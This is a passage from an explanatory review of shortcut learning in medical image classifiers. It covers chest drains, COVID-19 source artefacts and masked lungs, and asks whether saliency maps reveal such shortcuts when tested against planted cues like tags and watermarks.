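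Worse performance at a new hospital doesn't by itself show that a classifier used a shortcut. When Zech and colleagues tested a network trained at NIH on Mount Sinai's X-rays, its AUROC fell from 0.750 to 0.695, but Mount Sinai's labels also counted cases in which the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility. Performance can even fall within one institution. *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024) describes a COVID-19 classifier with an AUROC of 0.76 on one set of X-rays and 0.67 on a set collected over a longer period at the same institution.

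### Pneumothorax with and without a chest drain

A classifier that relies on chest drains to detect pneumothorax may miss untreated patients, who are in more danger than those with a drain.

In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019), Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues looked through the errors of a public copy of CheXNet and noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it missed had no chest drain. A radiologist then checked the pneumothorax cases in the test set and found a drain in 80% of them. The AUROC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. Precision was 0.90 with a drain and 0.60 without.

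The meaning of this gap depends on which X-rays without pneumothorax served as the comparison, which the paper doesn't specify. If every group had the same comparison X-rays, the overall AUROC would be the weighted average of the other two, 0.91, rather than the reported 0.87. If drained patients with pneumothorax were compared only with drained patients without it, the presence of a drain could not have raised the AUROC, because everyone in that group had one. The classifier may also find drained cases easier to recognise from the disease itself, because doctors tend to drain larger pneumothoraces.

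*Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) reports that classifiers performed better on cases with drains than on those without in both CheXpert and ChestX-ray14. In one example, the AUROC was 0.85 with drains, 0.77 without and 0.81 overall.

*Slicing Through Bias* (2024) provides more direct evidence that classifiers rely on the drain. Its classifiers gave higher probabilities of pneumothorax to X-rays with drains, whether or not the patient had a pneumothorax. Large pneumothoraces can't explain high scores in patients who have none. Patients with drains could still differ from other patients in other ways, such as having more medical equipment on or around them, so the strongest test would be to add or remove the drain without changing the rest of the X-ray.

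### COVID-19 and the source of the X-ray

Early in the pandemic, many researchers trained COVID-19 classifiers on positive X-rays from one source and negative X-rays from another. Any consistent difference between the sources then predicted the label perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt a training set of this kind from negative X-rays in ChestX-ray14 and 408 positive ones, many of them cropped from figures in scientific publications. They assembled a second set from two collections from the Valencia region of Spain, expecting fewer differences between positive and negative images.

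DeGrave and colleagues trained networks on each set and tested them on both. For networks trained on one set, the AUROC fell from 0.992 on new X-rays from the same sources to 0.76 on the other set. For networks trained on the other set, it fell from 0.995 to 0.70. Guessing gives 0.5, so the networks lost about half of their advantage over guessing in the first case and about 60% in the second.

DeGrave and colleagues also checked other explanations for the fall. Simpler networks had the same problem, so the size of the network didn't explain it. The labels could also have meant different things. X-rays chosen for publication probably show clear signs of COVID-19, whereas the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, and some patients who tested positive may have had normal-looking lungs. But the gap remained when DeGrave and colleagues counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist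 had noted signs of the disease.

The saliency maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often highlighted the left-right markers, the edges of the image or the diaphragm. These maps alone would be as ambiguous as any others, so DeGrave and colleagues swapped the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray and, for comparison, swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size.

| X-ray | Probability of COVID-19 before the swap | After the swap | Random patches with a larger effect |
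|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | about 1 in 1,000,000 | about 50% | 4 of 1,000 |
| Positive | above 99.9% | about 99% | 0 of 1,000 |

The probabilities here are converted from the paper's log odds. The swap showed that the classifier relied on the marker, which the maps had only suggested. Other features also mattered, because the positive X-ray was still classified as positive without its own marker. In a similar test, moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of a negative X-ray, where they tended to appear in positive ones, raised the predicted odds of COVID-19 several hundredfold, but the probability stayed below 1%.

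DeGrave and colleagues also trained image-generating networks to make COVID-negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. The networks made the lungs cloudier or clearer, as one would expect from real signs of COVID-19, but they often changed the markers and borders too. They learned from the collections of X-rays and not from the classifiers, so their changes show how positive and negative images differ, whether or not the classifiers use those differences. The classifiers' predictions reliably switched on the altered images, so at least some of the changes affected the predictions. This test can't show whether the lungs or the markers were responsible, because the networks changed both.

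A good result at a new hospital doesn't rule out shortcuts either, because some shortcuts work in many places. DeGrave and colleagues found that, in both sets, networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction in which the X-rays passed through the body. If men had COVID-19 more often than women in both sets, a classifier could use sex as a shortcut and still pass the external test. They conclude that real signs of disease account for only a minority of their classifiers' performance. They measured the loss of about half, but the rest of that conclusion is an inference, because they did not measure how much of the remaining performance came from such shortcuts.

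### Available information and used information

Removing the diseased region seems to test more directly whether a classifier needs it. Researchers either train a new network on images without the region or hide the region from a network already trained on complete images, and these two methods are easy to confuse.

| | Train a new network without the region | Hide the region from a trained network |
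|---|---|---|
| What it tests | Whether the rest of the image predicts the label | Whether this network needs the region |
| High AUROC | Other predictive information is available | The network can do without the region |
| Low AUROC | The new network found little else to use | The network needs the region, or the altered image confuses it |

Suppose every diseased patient in a dataset has both a lesion and a hospital marker, and no healthy patient has either. Network A relies only on the lesion, so its AUROC falls to 0.5 when the lesion is hidden. A new network trained on images without the lesion will learn to use the marker and can reach an AUROC of 1. The new network's AUROC therefore doesn't show what network A relies on.

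Network B adds one point for the lesion and one for the marker. With the lesion hidden, diseased patients score 1 and healthy patients score 0, so the AUROC is still 1, even though the lesion supplied half of each diseased patient's original score. A high AUROC after a region is hidden can therefore show that the network can classify patients without it, but not that the network didn't use it when it was visible. To find out whether the network used the region, researchers also have to look at how much the scores changed.

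Medical images contain a lot of information that nobody would want a classifier to use. ZME Science describes an experiment in which networks predicted from knee X-rays whether patients avoided beans (63% accuracy) or beer (73%). The X-rays also revealed the patient's sex and race and the clinic that took them, and the networks may have used this information to make their predictions. But a network that can use such information doesn't necessarily do so. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which medical classifiers often encoded age or sex, but this didn't always make their predictions unfair.

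### Brain scans without the tumour

In *Clever Hans effect found in a widely used brain tumour MRI dataset*, Wallis and Buvat (2022) classified tumours with high accuracy even when they gave the classifier no information about the tumour itself. They attribute this to how radiologists chose the slices in the dataset, which includes only some from each scan. A slice chosen because it shows the tumour well also reveals roughly where in the head the tumour is. Pituitary tumours, for example, grow at the base of the brain, so the surrounding anatomy alone could suggest the diagnosis.

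Akter and colleagues appear to have used the same dataset, and they report an accuracy of 93.6% and a hit rate of only 27% over all three types of tumour. Wallis and Buvat showed only that the anatomy around the tumour contained the information, which doesn't establish that Akter and colleagues' network used it and that the maps were right. To find out whether the network used it, Akter and colleagues would have needed to hide the tumours from their own trained network.

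In Alzheimer's research, it is also hard to decide what counts as a shortcut. *Clever Hans effect in a widely used Alzheimer's disease MRI dataset* (2025) trained the same type of network on eight versions of the same MRI scans. Six of the versions were in pure black and white, which removes the contrast between grey and white matter but keeps much of the brain's shape. The networks did about as well on these as on the ordinary scans, so they didn't need fine detail in the tissue.

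Brain shape can be real evidence, because Alzheimer's disease shrinks the brain, but it can also be a shortcut. Wargnier Dauchelle, Grenier and Sdika (2024), in *An unexpected confounder*, warn that networks can use brain shape to classify MRI scans even after software has removed the skull.

### Chest X-rays without the lungs

Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024), in *Mask of truth*, used both designs on the same data. They made five versions of each of 93,203 X-rays from PadChest, a Spanish collection: the full image, two with the lungs blacked out, and two with only the lungs kept. In each pair, one version used the outline of the lungs and the other used a rectangular box around them. They trained networks on each version to detect five findings, then tested every network on every version.

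The networks trained on images without the lungs still did well. When Sourget and colleagues trained and tested on the same version of the images, the AUROC for pleural effusion was between 0.85 and 0.93 for all five versions. For pneumonia, the lowest AUROC was 0.74, from networks trained with a box over the lungs. A simple model given only the patient's year of birth and sex and the direction of the X-ray reached 0.72 for effusion and 0.60 for pneumonia. The area outside the lungs must therefore contain predictive information beyond those three facts.

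Sourget and colleagues then tested the networks trained on full images. For all five findings, these networks did better on X-rays without the lungs than on X-rays with only the lungs. For atelectasis, effusion and pneumonia, their performance with only the lungs was close to chance or worse. Pneumonia is a disease of the lungs, so this is strong evidence that the networks depended on something outside the lung outline.

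The area outside that outline can also contain real signs of disease. Fluid from an effusion collects between the lung and the chest wall, and software that traces the lung may leave some of it out. The heart lies between the lungs, so it remains visible when only the lungs are blacked out. When Sourget and colleagues widened the lung outline by a moderate margin, networks given only the area inside it regained most of their performance. The useful information was therefore often close to the lungs, where real signs of disease are plausible. For pneumonia, however, the networks trained on full images still did better than chance as the black area grew, until it covered the whole X-ray.

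A radiology resident also looked at 75 of the X-rays. The resident identified only 2 of the 35 findings in images without lungs, and one of these was an enlarged heart, which was still visible. This suggests that the networks used information that doctors don't. But the comparison favours the networks, because some had trained on thousands of X-rays without lungs, while the resident had practised on ten images. The resident also didn't know the direction of the X-ray, which affects how large the heart looks.

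Real signs of disease should also be useful at another hospital. Sourget and colleagues tested their networks on full images from ChestX-ray14:

| Training images | Atelectasis | Enlarged heart | Effusion | Pneumonia | Pneumothorax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full X-rays | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| Only the lungs | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Box over the lungs | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.54 |

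The networks trained with a box over the lungs lost nearly all their ability, as expected if they had learned shortcuts specific to PadChest. But the networks trained only on the lungs did little better. This training included no complete X-rays for either group, so the unfamiliar format may have lowered both groups' results.

Sourget and colleagues report that Haynes and colleagues tested COVID-19 classifiers on X-rays with the lungs removed, and the classifiers could still tell healthy patients from unhealthy ones. This was especially true of networks that had no earlier training on a related task.

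### Eye photographs without the optic disc

Sourget and colleagues repeated the experiment on 1,345 photographs of the eye, with glaucoma as the diagnosis and the optic disc as the region to hide. This time the networks did depend on the optic disc. In each row of the table, the networks were trained and tested on the same kind of image.

| What the photographs showed | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Everything | 0.68 |
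| Only the disc | 0.78 |
| Only a box around the disc | 0.64 |
| Everything except the disc | 0.58 |
| Everything except a box around the disc | 0.44 |

Without the disc, the networks performed close to chance or worse. They did best when they saw only the disc, so the rest of the photograph seems to have hurt their performance more than it helped. This result can't be assumed to hold for glaucoma in general, because Sourget and colleagues mention an earlier study by Hemelings and colleagues in which networks trained without the disc did well. Those networks may have found real signs of glaucoma in the nerve fibres around the disc.

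A network can use the right region of an image but the wrong feature within it. Doctors judge glaucoma partly by how much of the optic disc is taken up by the cup, its central hollow. The size of the disc alone is not a sign of the disease. But when Sourget and colleagues slightly enlarged the visible area around the disc in the glaucoma photographs and left the healthy ones unchanged, the AUROC of the networks trained only on discs rose to 1. The networks had evidently learned to associate a larger disc with glaucoma. A saliency map that marked the disc would count as a hit, even though the network was using a shortcut.

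### How common are shortcuts?

Recent research suggests that a classifier's reliance on shortcuts depends mainly on its training data. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) compared ways of training networks to avoid shortcuts. One task was to detect pleural effusion in CheXpert X-rays in which the patient's sex was linked to the label. How much the networks relied on a shortcut depended on how strongly it was linked to the label in the training data, which agrees with what Zech and colleagues found when they varied the pneumonia rates. Large datasets that combine many hospitals may therefore be riskier than they look if the hospitals treat different kinds of patients.

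There is less evidence about vision-language models. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026), which covered both general-purpose models and models adapted to medicine, found that good average accuracy can hide very poor accuracy on particular findings, much as the overall AUROC for pneumothorax hid the poor results for patients without drains. A model may do badly on a finding because it never learned to recognise it, not because it relies on a shortcut.

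None of these studies estimates what share of medical classifiers rely on shortcuts. Many also chose datasets in which a shortcut was likely, so their results can't indicate how many misplaced saliency maps are due to the classifier.

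## What happens when researchers plant a cue and know the classifier uses it?

When researchers plant a visible mark that predicts the label, many saliency methods highlight it. But several of them also highlight it when the classifier doesn't rely on it, so a highlighted mark is weak evidence that a classifier uses it. Researchers can make this comparison because they choose which images get the mark, which lets them train one classifier that relies on it and another that doesn't.

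### Why the experiment needs two classifiers

To make a classifier rely on the mark, researchers add it to most of the diseased training images and to few or none of the healthy ones. They then test the classifier on images in which the mark is equally common in both groups. If the AUROC falls, it was relying on the mark. They also train a second classifier on images in which the mark is equally common in both groups, so the mark doesn't help it predict the label. Its AUROC should stay about the same whether or not the mark accompanies the disease in the test images.

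| | Test image has the mark | Test image lacks the mark |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier relies on the mark | The map should highlight the mark | There is no mark to highlight |
| Classifier doesn't rely on the mark | The map should not highlight the mark | There is no mark to highlight |

An edge detector, which involves no classifier, would highlight the mark in both cells on the left. If researchers trained only the first classifier, they would conclude that the edge detector had revealed the shortcut. Comparing images with and without the mark wouldn't expose the mistake, because the edge detector's output also changes when the mark appears. To catch it, researchers have to show both classifiers the same marked images and check whether the maps differ.

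Images without the mark can be harder to interpret than the table suggests. If the mark always appears in the same corner, an empty corner is evidence against the disease, and a classifier may use it. A map that highlights the empty corner could then be correctly showing what the classifier used.

### Three marks in chest X-rays

Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023), in *Right for the Wrong Reason*, planted three kinds of marks in CheXpert X-rays and trained classifiers to detect an enlarged heart. The first was a hospital tag in the lower left corner. The second was a set of bright vertical lines, like those that foreign material in the X-ray machine can cause. The third was a slanted obstruction across the lower part of the image, which the researchers had noticed in many real CheXpert images.

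They added a mark to 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the X-rays with an enlarged heart and never to the others. If $p$ is the share of positive images with the mark, a classifier that used only the mark would have an AUROC of $(1+p)/2$, by the same reasoning as for a classifier that only recognises the hospital. That is 0.6 when $p$ is 20%, 0.9 when it is 80% and 1 when it is 100%. The AUROC of the real classifiers also rose with $p$ and came close to 1 at 100%.

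The test images had the same share of marks as the training images, so the high AUROC gave no warning that anything was wrong. To make sure that the mark mattered, Sun and colleagues scored a map only if adding the mark to that X-ray reversed the prediction. They used up to 100 such images per test and calculated two scores:

- Confounder sensitivity is the share of the mark's pixels that are among the top 10% of pixels in the map. If a tag covers 500 pixels and 400 of them are in the top 10%, the sensitivity is 0.8. A random map would score about 0.1.
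- Normalised cross-correlation measures how alike the maps are for the same X-ray with and without the mark. The prediction has reversed, so the map should change, and a low value is better.

They tested five saliency methods on a standard network, ResNet50: guided backpropagation, Grad-CAM, SHAP, LIME (which fits a simple model to the network's behaviour around one image) and Gifsplanation (which generates altered versions of the X-ray that change the prediction). They also tested Attri-Net, a classifier that produces its own maps. It generates a map for each disease, then predicts the disease from that map using logistic regression, a simple weighted sum.

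SHAP and Attri-Net came closest to combining high sensitivity with low correlation. SHAP was extremely good at finding the tag but struggled with the bright lines. Sun and colleagues attribute this to SHAP scoring whole patches of the image, since one patch can easily cover a small tag but not a long thin line. In their example with the lines, only Attri-Net highlighted them in a way a person could interpret. The gradient-based methods did poorly. Guided backpropagation, for example, had similar sensitivity whether or not the classifier had seen the mark in training.

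The test suited SHAP because the images were selected by nearly the same operation that SHAP performs. Sun and colleagues chose images in which adding the mark changed the prediction, and this version of SHAP hides and restores patches of the image and records how the output changes. This similarity can't fully explain why SHAP did better than LIME, though, because LIME also works by altering parts of the image.

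Attri-Net doesn't help explain a classifier that a hospital already has, because it replaces the classifier as well as the map. In the examples, SHAP highlighted only the mark, while Attri-Net also highlighted signs of an enlarged heart. Sun and colleagues suggest that the two classifiers may have reached their decisions differently.

The classifiers trained at 0% were the control, and an ideal method would have a sensitivity of zero for them. But the rule for selecting images weakens this control. If a mark reverses the prediction of a classifier that was trained without it, the classifier is responding to the mark on that image, and a map that highlights the mark may be correct.

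### Hand and knee X-rays

*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) had a clearer control. The researchers trained networks to sort X-rays of children's hands into five stages of bone development and X-rays of knees into five grades of arthritis. They planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in the images and linked each cue to a single class, such as hands from before puberty.

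To measure reliance, the researchers took unmarked images that the network had assigned to a class other than the one linked to the mark. They added the mark and measured the percentage that the network then assigned to the linked class. They called a network reliant if this exceeded 85%, and normal if it was below 10% for every class and every mark.

They then compared maps by structural similarity. As a rule of thumb, they treated values of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The table shows the results for the hospital tag on hand X-rays. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many noisy copies of the image.

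| Maps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliant network with the tag, and an ideal map of the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal network with the tag, and an ideal map of the tag | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Reliant and normal networks, both with the tag | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Reliant and normal networks, both without the tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

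All four methods found the tag when the network relied on it, but their maps also moderately resembled the tag when the network ignored it. The plain gradient's similarity score fell only from 0.65 to 0.56. Guided backpropagation scored highest when the network relied on the tag, but it also produced the most false alarms. On the knee X-rays, the gradient's score fell from 0.51 to 0.42. None of the methods reliably showed that a network relied on the blurred background.

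### Marks that nobody knows to look for

The last row of that table represents someone who doesn't know about the tag and looks only at X-rays without one. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that this person would not learn from the maps that the network relies on the tag. But for three of the methods, the similarity was weak by their own rule, so the maps of the two networks did differ. The difference probably wouldn't help, because maps from two sound networks can differ just as much. Arun and colleagues found similarities as low as 0.18 when they trained the same architecture twice. Interpreting the last row would require the same comparison between two normal networks.

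Adebayo and colleagues also ran an experiment with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend using a dog-breed classifier. Only some knew that the classifier might rely on a planted mark. When it did rely on the mark, the median rating without any explanation was 4. With SmoothGrad maps, the median was 3, even among participants who knew to look for the mark.

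Only one group rejected the classifier that relied on the planted cue, with a median of 2. That group knew about the marks and used a different tool, concept activation, which measures how sensitive a class score is to a concept the user supplies as a set of example images. The tool can't detect a shortcut the user hasn't thought of, and it also failed to detect the blur. Adebayo and colleagues recommend using saliency maps only to confirm a suspicion about a visible mark, by making maps for images that contain the mark and for the class linked to it.

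Maps may contain more information than people can see. In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replaced the human viewer with a neural network. For each planted mark, they trained 100 classifiers that relied on it and 100 that didn't, using simple images of geometric shapes. The network learned to tell the two kinds of classifier apart using maps from 70 of each, and was then tested on maps from the remaining 30 of each. With integrated gradients, it was right 72% to 83% of the time on flat shapes and at least 98% of the time on three-dimensional ones. On the three-dimensional shapes, it succeeded even with images that had no mark and belonged to a class unrelated to the mark, in which a person would see nothing suspicious.

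Cardozo and colleagues describe this as evidence that maps can reveal unknown shortcuts, but the mark was unknown only to a hypothetical human user. The network had learned from dozens of classifiers that relied on that mark, and a hospital that didn't suspect the mark would have no such collection. The reliant and normal classifiers had also learned from different training images, so the network may have picked up other effects of that difference.

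Cardozo and colleagues also criticise the use of structural similarity. In one toy example, maps of pure noise scored 0.97 on Adebayo and colleagues' measure for a known mark, while ideal maps scored 1.00. The values in the table are therefore easier to compare with each other than to judge against a fixed scale.

### Watermarks on cats and dogs

The most direct test of reliance against presence used photographs of pets, not medical images. Clark and colleagues trained networks to tell 4,800 cats from 4,800 dogs. They added a translucent watermark to the upper part of some pictures, always in the same position. In the linked version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had it. In the balanced version, half of each had it, and in the last version none did. They tested every network on new images from all three versions and report these average AUROCs:

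| Training images | Tested on linked images | Tested on balanced images | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linked | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| No watermarks | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The networks trained on linked images lost much of their accuracy when the link disappeared, which shows that they had relied on the watermark. The distribution of watermarks made almost no difference to the accuracy of the networks trained on balanced images.

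Clark and colleagues then made maps with integrated gradients, gradient SHAP, two versions of layer-wise relevance propagation, and deconvolution, an older relative of guided backpropagation. They divided the average score inside the watermarked area by the average over the whole image. The ratio was typically about 2 with the watermark and about 1 without it, regardless of how the network was trained.

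Whether the test image had a watermark accounted for 45% to 67% of the variation in the ratio ($R^2$), depending on the method. Whether the network had learned from linked or balanced images accounted for only 2% or 3%. The ratio was slightly higher for the linked networks. This difference was statistically significant because there were so many images, but it would be of little use to someone looking at a single map.

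The maps gave the watermark the highest scores in networks that had never seen one. These maps may not be entirely wrong. The AUROC of those networks fell from 0.90 to 0.85 when most of the dogs had watermarks, so the unfamiliar mark did affect their output. The balanced networks may also have used the watermark's pixels as a suppressor variable, to cancel out the brightness it added. Clark and colleagues want a map to highlight features that are informative about the label, a stricter requirement than faithfulness. Their result is therefore stronger evidence that these maps can't identify a shortcut than that they misreport what affects the output.

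They also ignored the signs of the scores, so the maps for two networks could look the same even if the watermark counted towards "dog" in one and was partly cancelled in the other.

But another experiment is evidence against the maps being faithful. Clark and colleagues reversed the numerical code for colour, so that high numbers meant dark pixels instead of bright ones, and trained the networks again. The pictures contained the same information and the networks were about as accurate. Yet gradient SHAP and one version of layer-wise relevance propagation now gave the watermarked area less weight when the watermark was present. So did integrated gradients, except in networks trained without watermarks. With integrated gradients and a black baseline, a bright feature such as a watermark, or a tube or metal marker on an X-ray, can score highly just because its pixel values are large.

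Clark and colleagues found much the same with a cue that had no particular location. They trained networks to distinguish animals from vehicles after darkening half the animal pictures and brightening half the vehicle pictures. The AUROC fell from 0.97 to 0.64 when they removed the link between lightness and the label. For four of the five methods (all but deconvolution), the weight the maps gave to lightness mostly followed how bright the test picture was, whether or not lightness had predicted the label in training.

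### Artificial lesions in brain scans

Oliveira, Wilming and colleagues (2024) used artificial lesions in place of real disease in *Benchmarking the influence of pre-training on explanation performance in MR image classification*. They added bright spots to MRI slices from about 1,000 healthy adults, imitating the white matter hyperintensities that are common in ageing brains. Each slice contained three to five spots in random places, and the classifier had to tell whether they were round or irregular.

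The class depended on the compactness of the lesion, $4\pi A/P^2$, where $A$ is its area and $P$ its perimeter. A circle scores 1 and a strip ten times as long as it is wide scores 0.26. Round lesions had to score above 0.8 and irregular ones below 0.4.

Oliveira and colleagues measured precision. If the lesions in a slice covered 300 pixels, they took the 300 highest-scoring pixels of the map and calculated the share that lay on a lesion. They tested seven methods, including the gradient, integrated gradients, gradient SHAP and guided backpropagation, on 2,371 slices that every network had classified correctly.

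In the example Oliveira and colleagues show, most maps found most of the lesions but few found all of them. Across the whole set, they report that precision varied widely between methods applied to the same network. Even with the same method, it ranged from very good to very poor between slices, although every prediction was correct. More accurate networks tended to have better maps. Among equally accurate networks, those first trained on MRI scans had better maps than those first trained on ordinary photographs.

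These differences don't show whether the method or the classifier was at fault. All the lesions in a slice had the same shape, so a network could classify the slice from one of them and ignore the rest. A faithful map would then miss several lesions. A network that judged shape from the border might also make little use of the middle of each lesion, which would lower a faithful map's precision too. The only network that certainly hadn't learned to use the lesions was an untrained one with random weights. Oliveira and colleagues didn't train a network on a task where the lesions were present but irrelevant.

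Another simulation added a disease and a shortcut to brain scans. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) reports that the shortcut appeared in 70% of the scans with the disease and 30% of the others, either near the disease or far from it. *Towards objective and systematic evaluation of bias in artificial intelligence* (2023) reports that the saliency maps strongly highlighted both regions, whether the shortcut was near or far. One would want this result from a faithful map, but the networks were trained with the shortcut. Without maps from networks that had learned to ignore it, one can't tell how much of the highlighting reflected the networks' reliance on it.

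### Known signals without altered images

Planted marks can look unnatural, so Siegel, Cole and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging*, altered the labels instead of the images. They used brain scans from about 45,000 people. In one set of tasks, a network had to predict a measurement of a single brain structure, such as the volume of the caudate nucleus.

The sizes of brain structures are related, so a network could estimate the size of one from the others without using the part of the scan that shows it. Siegel and colleagues therefore removed the part of each measurement that they could predict from the rest of the brain and trained the networks to predict what was left. When they erased the structure from the scans, the networks' predictions lost almost all their accuracy.

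Grad-CAM often failed to place the correct structure among its three highest-scoring regions, and layer-wise relevance propagation frequently highlighted unrelated regions. SmoothGrad was consistently accurate, including in a task with real lesions. But on ordinary photographs, Grad-CAM and layer-wise relevance propagation did better than SmoothGrad.

Siegel and colleagues treat anything highlighted outside the structure as an error of the saliency method, but their correction may have made other regions useful. Let $x$ be the volume of the structure, $g$ the brain-wide factors such as head size, and $\beta$ the strength of the relationship between them. The network has to predict

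$$r=x-\beta g .$$

The network needs both $x$ and $g$ to calculate $r$ exactly, although $g$ alone carries no information about $r$, so the rest of the brain is a suppressor. Erasing the structure would ruin the prediction whether or not the network also used the rest of the brain, so the check can't rule out that it did. Some of the highlighting that counted as false could therefore have been faithful to what the network used.

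This objection doesn't explain Grad-CAM's failures. The networks couldn't make their predictions without the structure, yet Grad-CAM often failed to highlight it. Because the evidence that the classifier relies on the structure comes from outside the map, the saliency method is probably at fault.

### Why the results differ

| Study | What the network could rely on | Control network | Main result |
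|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Tag, lines or obstruction in chest X-rays | Trained without marks, but scored only where the mark reversed the prediction | SHAP and Attri-Net did best |
| Adebayo and colleagues | Tag, stripes or blur in hand and knee X-rays | Confirmed not to rely on the mark | Maps found the tag, with many false alarms |
| Clark and colleagues | Watermark on photographs | Trained with balanced watermarks or none | Maps followed the presence of the mark |
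| Oliveira and colleagues | Bright lesions in MRI slices | Untrained | Quality varied widely |
| Siegel and colleagues | Real brain structures | None, but erasing the structure ruined predictions | SmoothGrad did well and Grad-CAM badly |

The controls explain much of the apparent disagreement. Adebayo and colleagues first tested only networks that relied on the tag, and that comparison alone would have made all four of their methods look useful. The false alarms appeared when they gave the same tagged images to a network that ignored the tag.

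SHAP did well on chest X-rays and gradient SHAP did badly on cats and dogs, but they are different methods despite their similar names. SHAP hides patches of the image and measures how the classifier's output changes. Gradient SHAP relies on gradients and is closer to integrated gradients, which gave very similar results in Clark and colleagues' experiments. None of these experiments shows how patch-based SHAP would do on the watermarks. Only Sun and colleagues and Siegel and colleagues tested Grad-CAM, which produced many of the misplaced maps in medical studies, and it did poorly in both sets of experiments.

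Saliency methods also found compact tags more easily than lines, and lines more easily than blur. A method that scores large patches has an advantage when the tag fits inside one patch.

Finally, each study used a different score, and a score can rate a bad map highly. Confounder sensitivity measures only whether the map covers the mark, and Oliveira and colleagues' precision measures whether the map avoids everything else. In *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) tested the scores themselves by placing geometric shapes on busy backgrounds unrelated to the class, so that the correct map was known. One popular measure of faithfulness multiplies the image by the map and checks how far the network's confidence drops. A useless map with nearly the same value everywhere scored about as well as real maps on this measure, presumably because multiplying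 by it only dims the image. Of all the scores they compared, this one agreed least with the true quality of the maps.

### How closely a planted cue resembles a disease

Most planted marks resemble a hospital's marker more than a disease. They have sharp edges and look much the same in every patient, whereas pneumonia is hazy and varies in size and position. The experiments are therefore better evidence of whether a map would reveal a shortcut than of whether it would find a disease the classifier relies on.

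Clark and colleagues, some of whom had also worked on the study of artificial lesions in MRI slices, warn that such lesions can make saliency methods look better than they are because the lesions stand out. They recommend planting cues that blend into the image. A method that finds a bright spot may still miss faint consolidation. Missing a conspicuous mark is more worrying because the task was easy, but a method that fails on photographs may not fail on scans. Siegel and colleagues' reversed ranking is a reason for caution about generalizing from either success or failure.

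The lesions in the MRI slices looked fairly realistic, but the task was unrealistic. Doctors don't diagnose patients by whether such lesions are round or irregular, and Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction has no direct basis in physiology. They chose it because, if the task were to tell healthy brains from diseased ones, the correct map for a healthy brain would be undefined. They defend using artificial data by pointing out that experts' outlines can be wrong or incomplete.

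Classifiers also rely on planted cues in a simpler way than they rely on real ones. Adebayo and colleagues kept only networks that the mark could sway almost always or almost never. Real classifiers often combine several cues. In the COVID-19 study, for example, the classifier still labelled a positive X-ray as positive after the image lost its marker. Some real shortcuts, such as the type of X-ray machine, may affect the whole image. The most similar planted cues were blur and overall lightness, and the maps performed badly on both.

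A hospital with only a finished classifier may be able to train another to compare it with. Achara and colleagues did this for a natural cue, the patient's sex, in chest X-rays and brain scans. They trained one network on data in which sex was unrelated to the diagnosis and another to predict sex. They divided every image into regions, ranked the regions by saliency, and took each region's median rank across the test set. They then measured how far the suspect classifier's ranking had shifted from the first network's towards the second's. The shift reflected how strongly sex was linked to the diagnosis in the training data. Averaging over many images may reveal a difference too small to see in a single map, and errors that affect all the networks equally may partly cancel out. But researchers still have to suspect the right cue and have a record of it for every patient.

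## Can hiding or editing parts of the image tell which one failed?

Researchers can hide part of an image from a trained classifier and measure how its output changes. Comparing the result with an expert's outline of the disease and the saliency map can often show whether the classifier or the saliency method caused a miss. But hiding a region creates an image unlike those the classifier was trained on, and two regions can contain the same evidence, so researchers need to interpret the results carefully. Software that realistically edits out the disease produces more natural images, but it may also change other things.

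### A test in two parts

Let $S(x)$ be the classifier's score for an image $x$, and let $x_{-R}$ be the same image with region $R$ hidden. The effect of hiding the region is

$$\Delta_R=S(x)-S(x_{-R}).$$

A reliance test compares how much the classifier's score changes when the diseased region is hidden with the average change when areas of the same size elsewhere are hidden. This comparison is needed because hiding any area may lower the score just by making the image look odd. A ranking test divides the whole image into regions and checks whether the saliency map ranks them in the same order as the score changes caused by hiding each one.

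Here is an invented X-ray of a patient with a pneumothorax and a chest drain, divided into five regions of equal size.

| Region | Effect of hiding it | Rank by effect | Rank in map A | Rank in map B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest drain | 2.0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Heart | 0.4 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Hospital marker | 0.3 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Trapped air | 0.2 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Shoulder | 0.1 | 5 | 5 | 3 |

Hiding the trapped air lowers the score by 0.2, while hiding one of the other regions lowers it by 0.7 on average. The classifier therefore fails the reliance test. For the ranking test, let $d$ be the difference between a region's two ranks and $n$ the number of regions. The rank correlation is

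$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$
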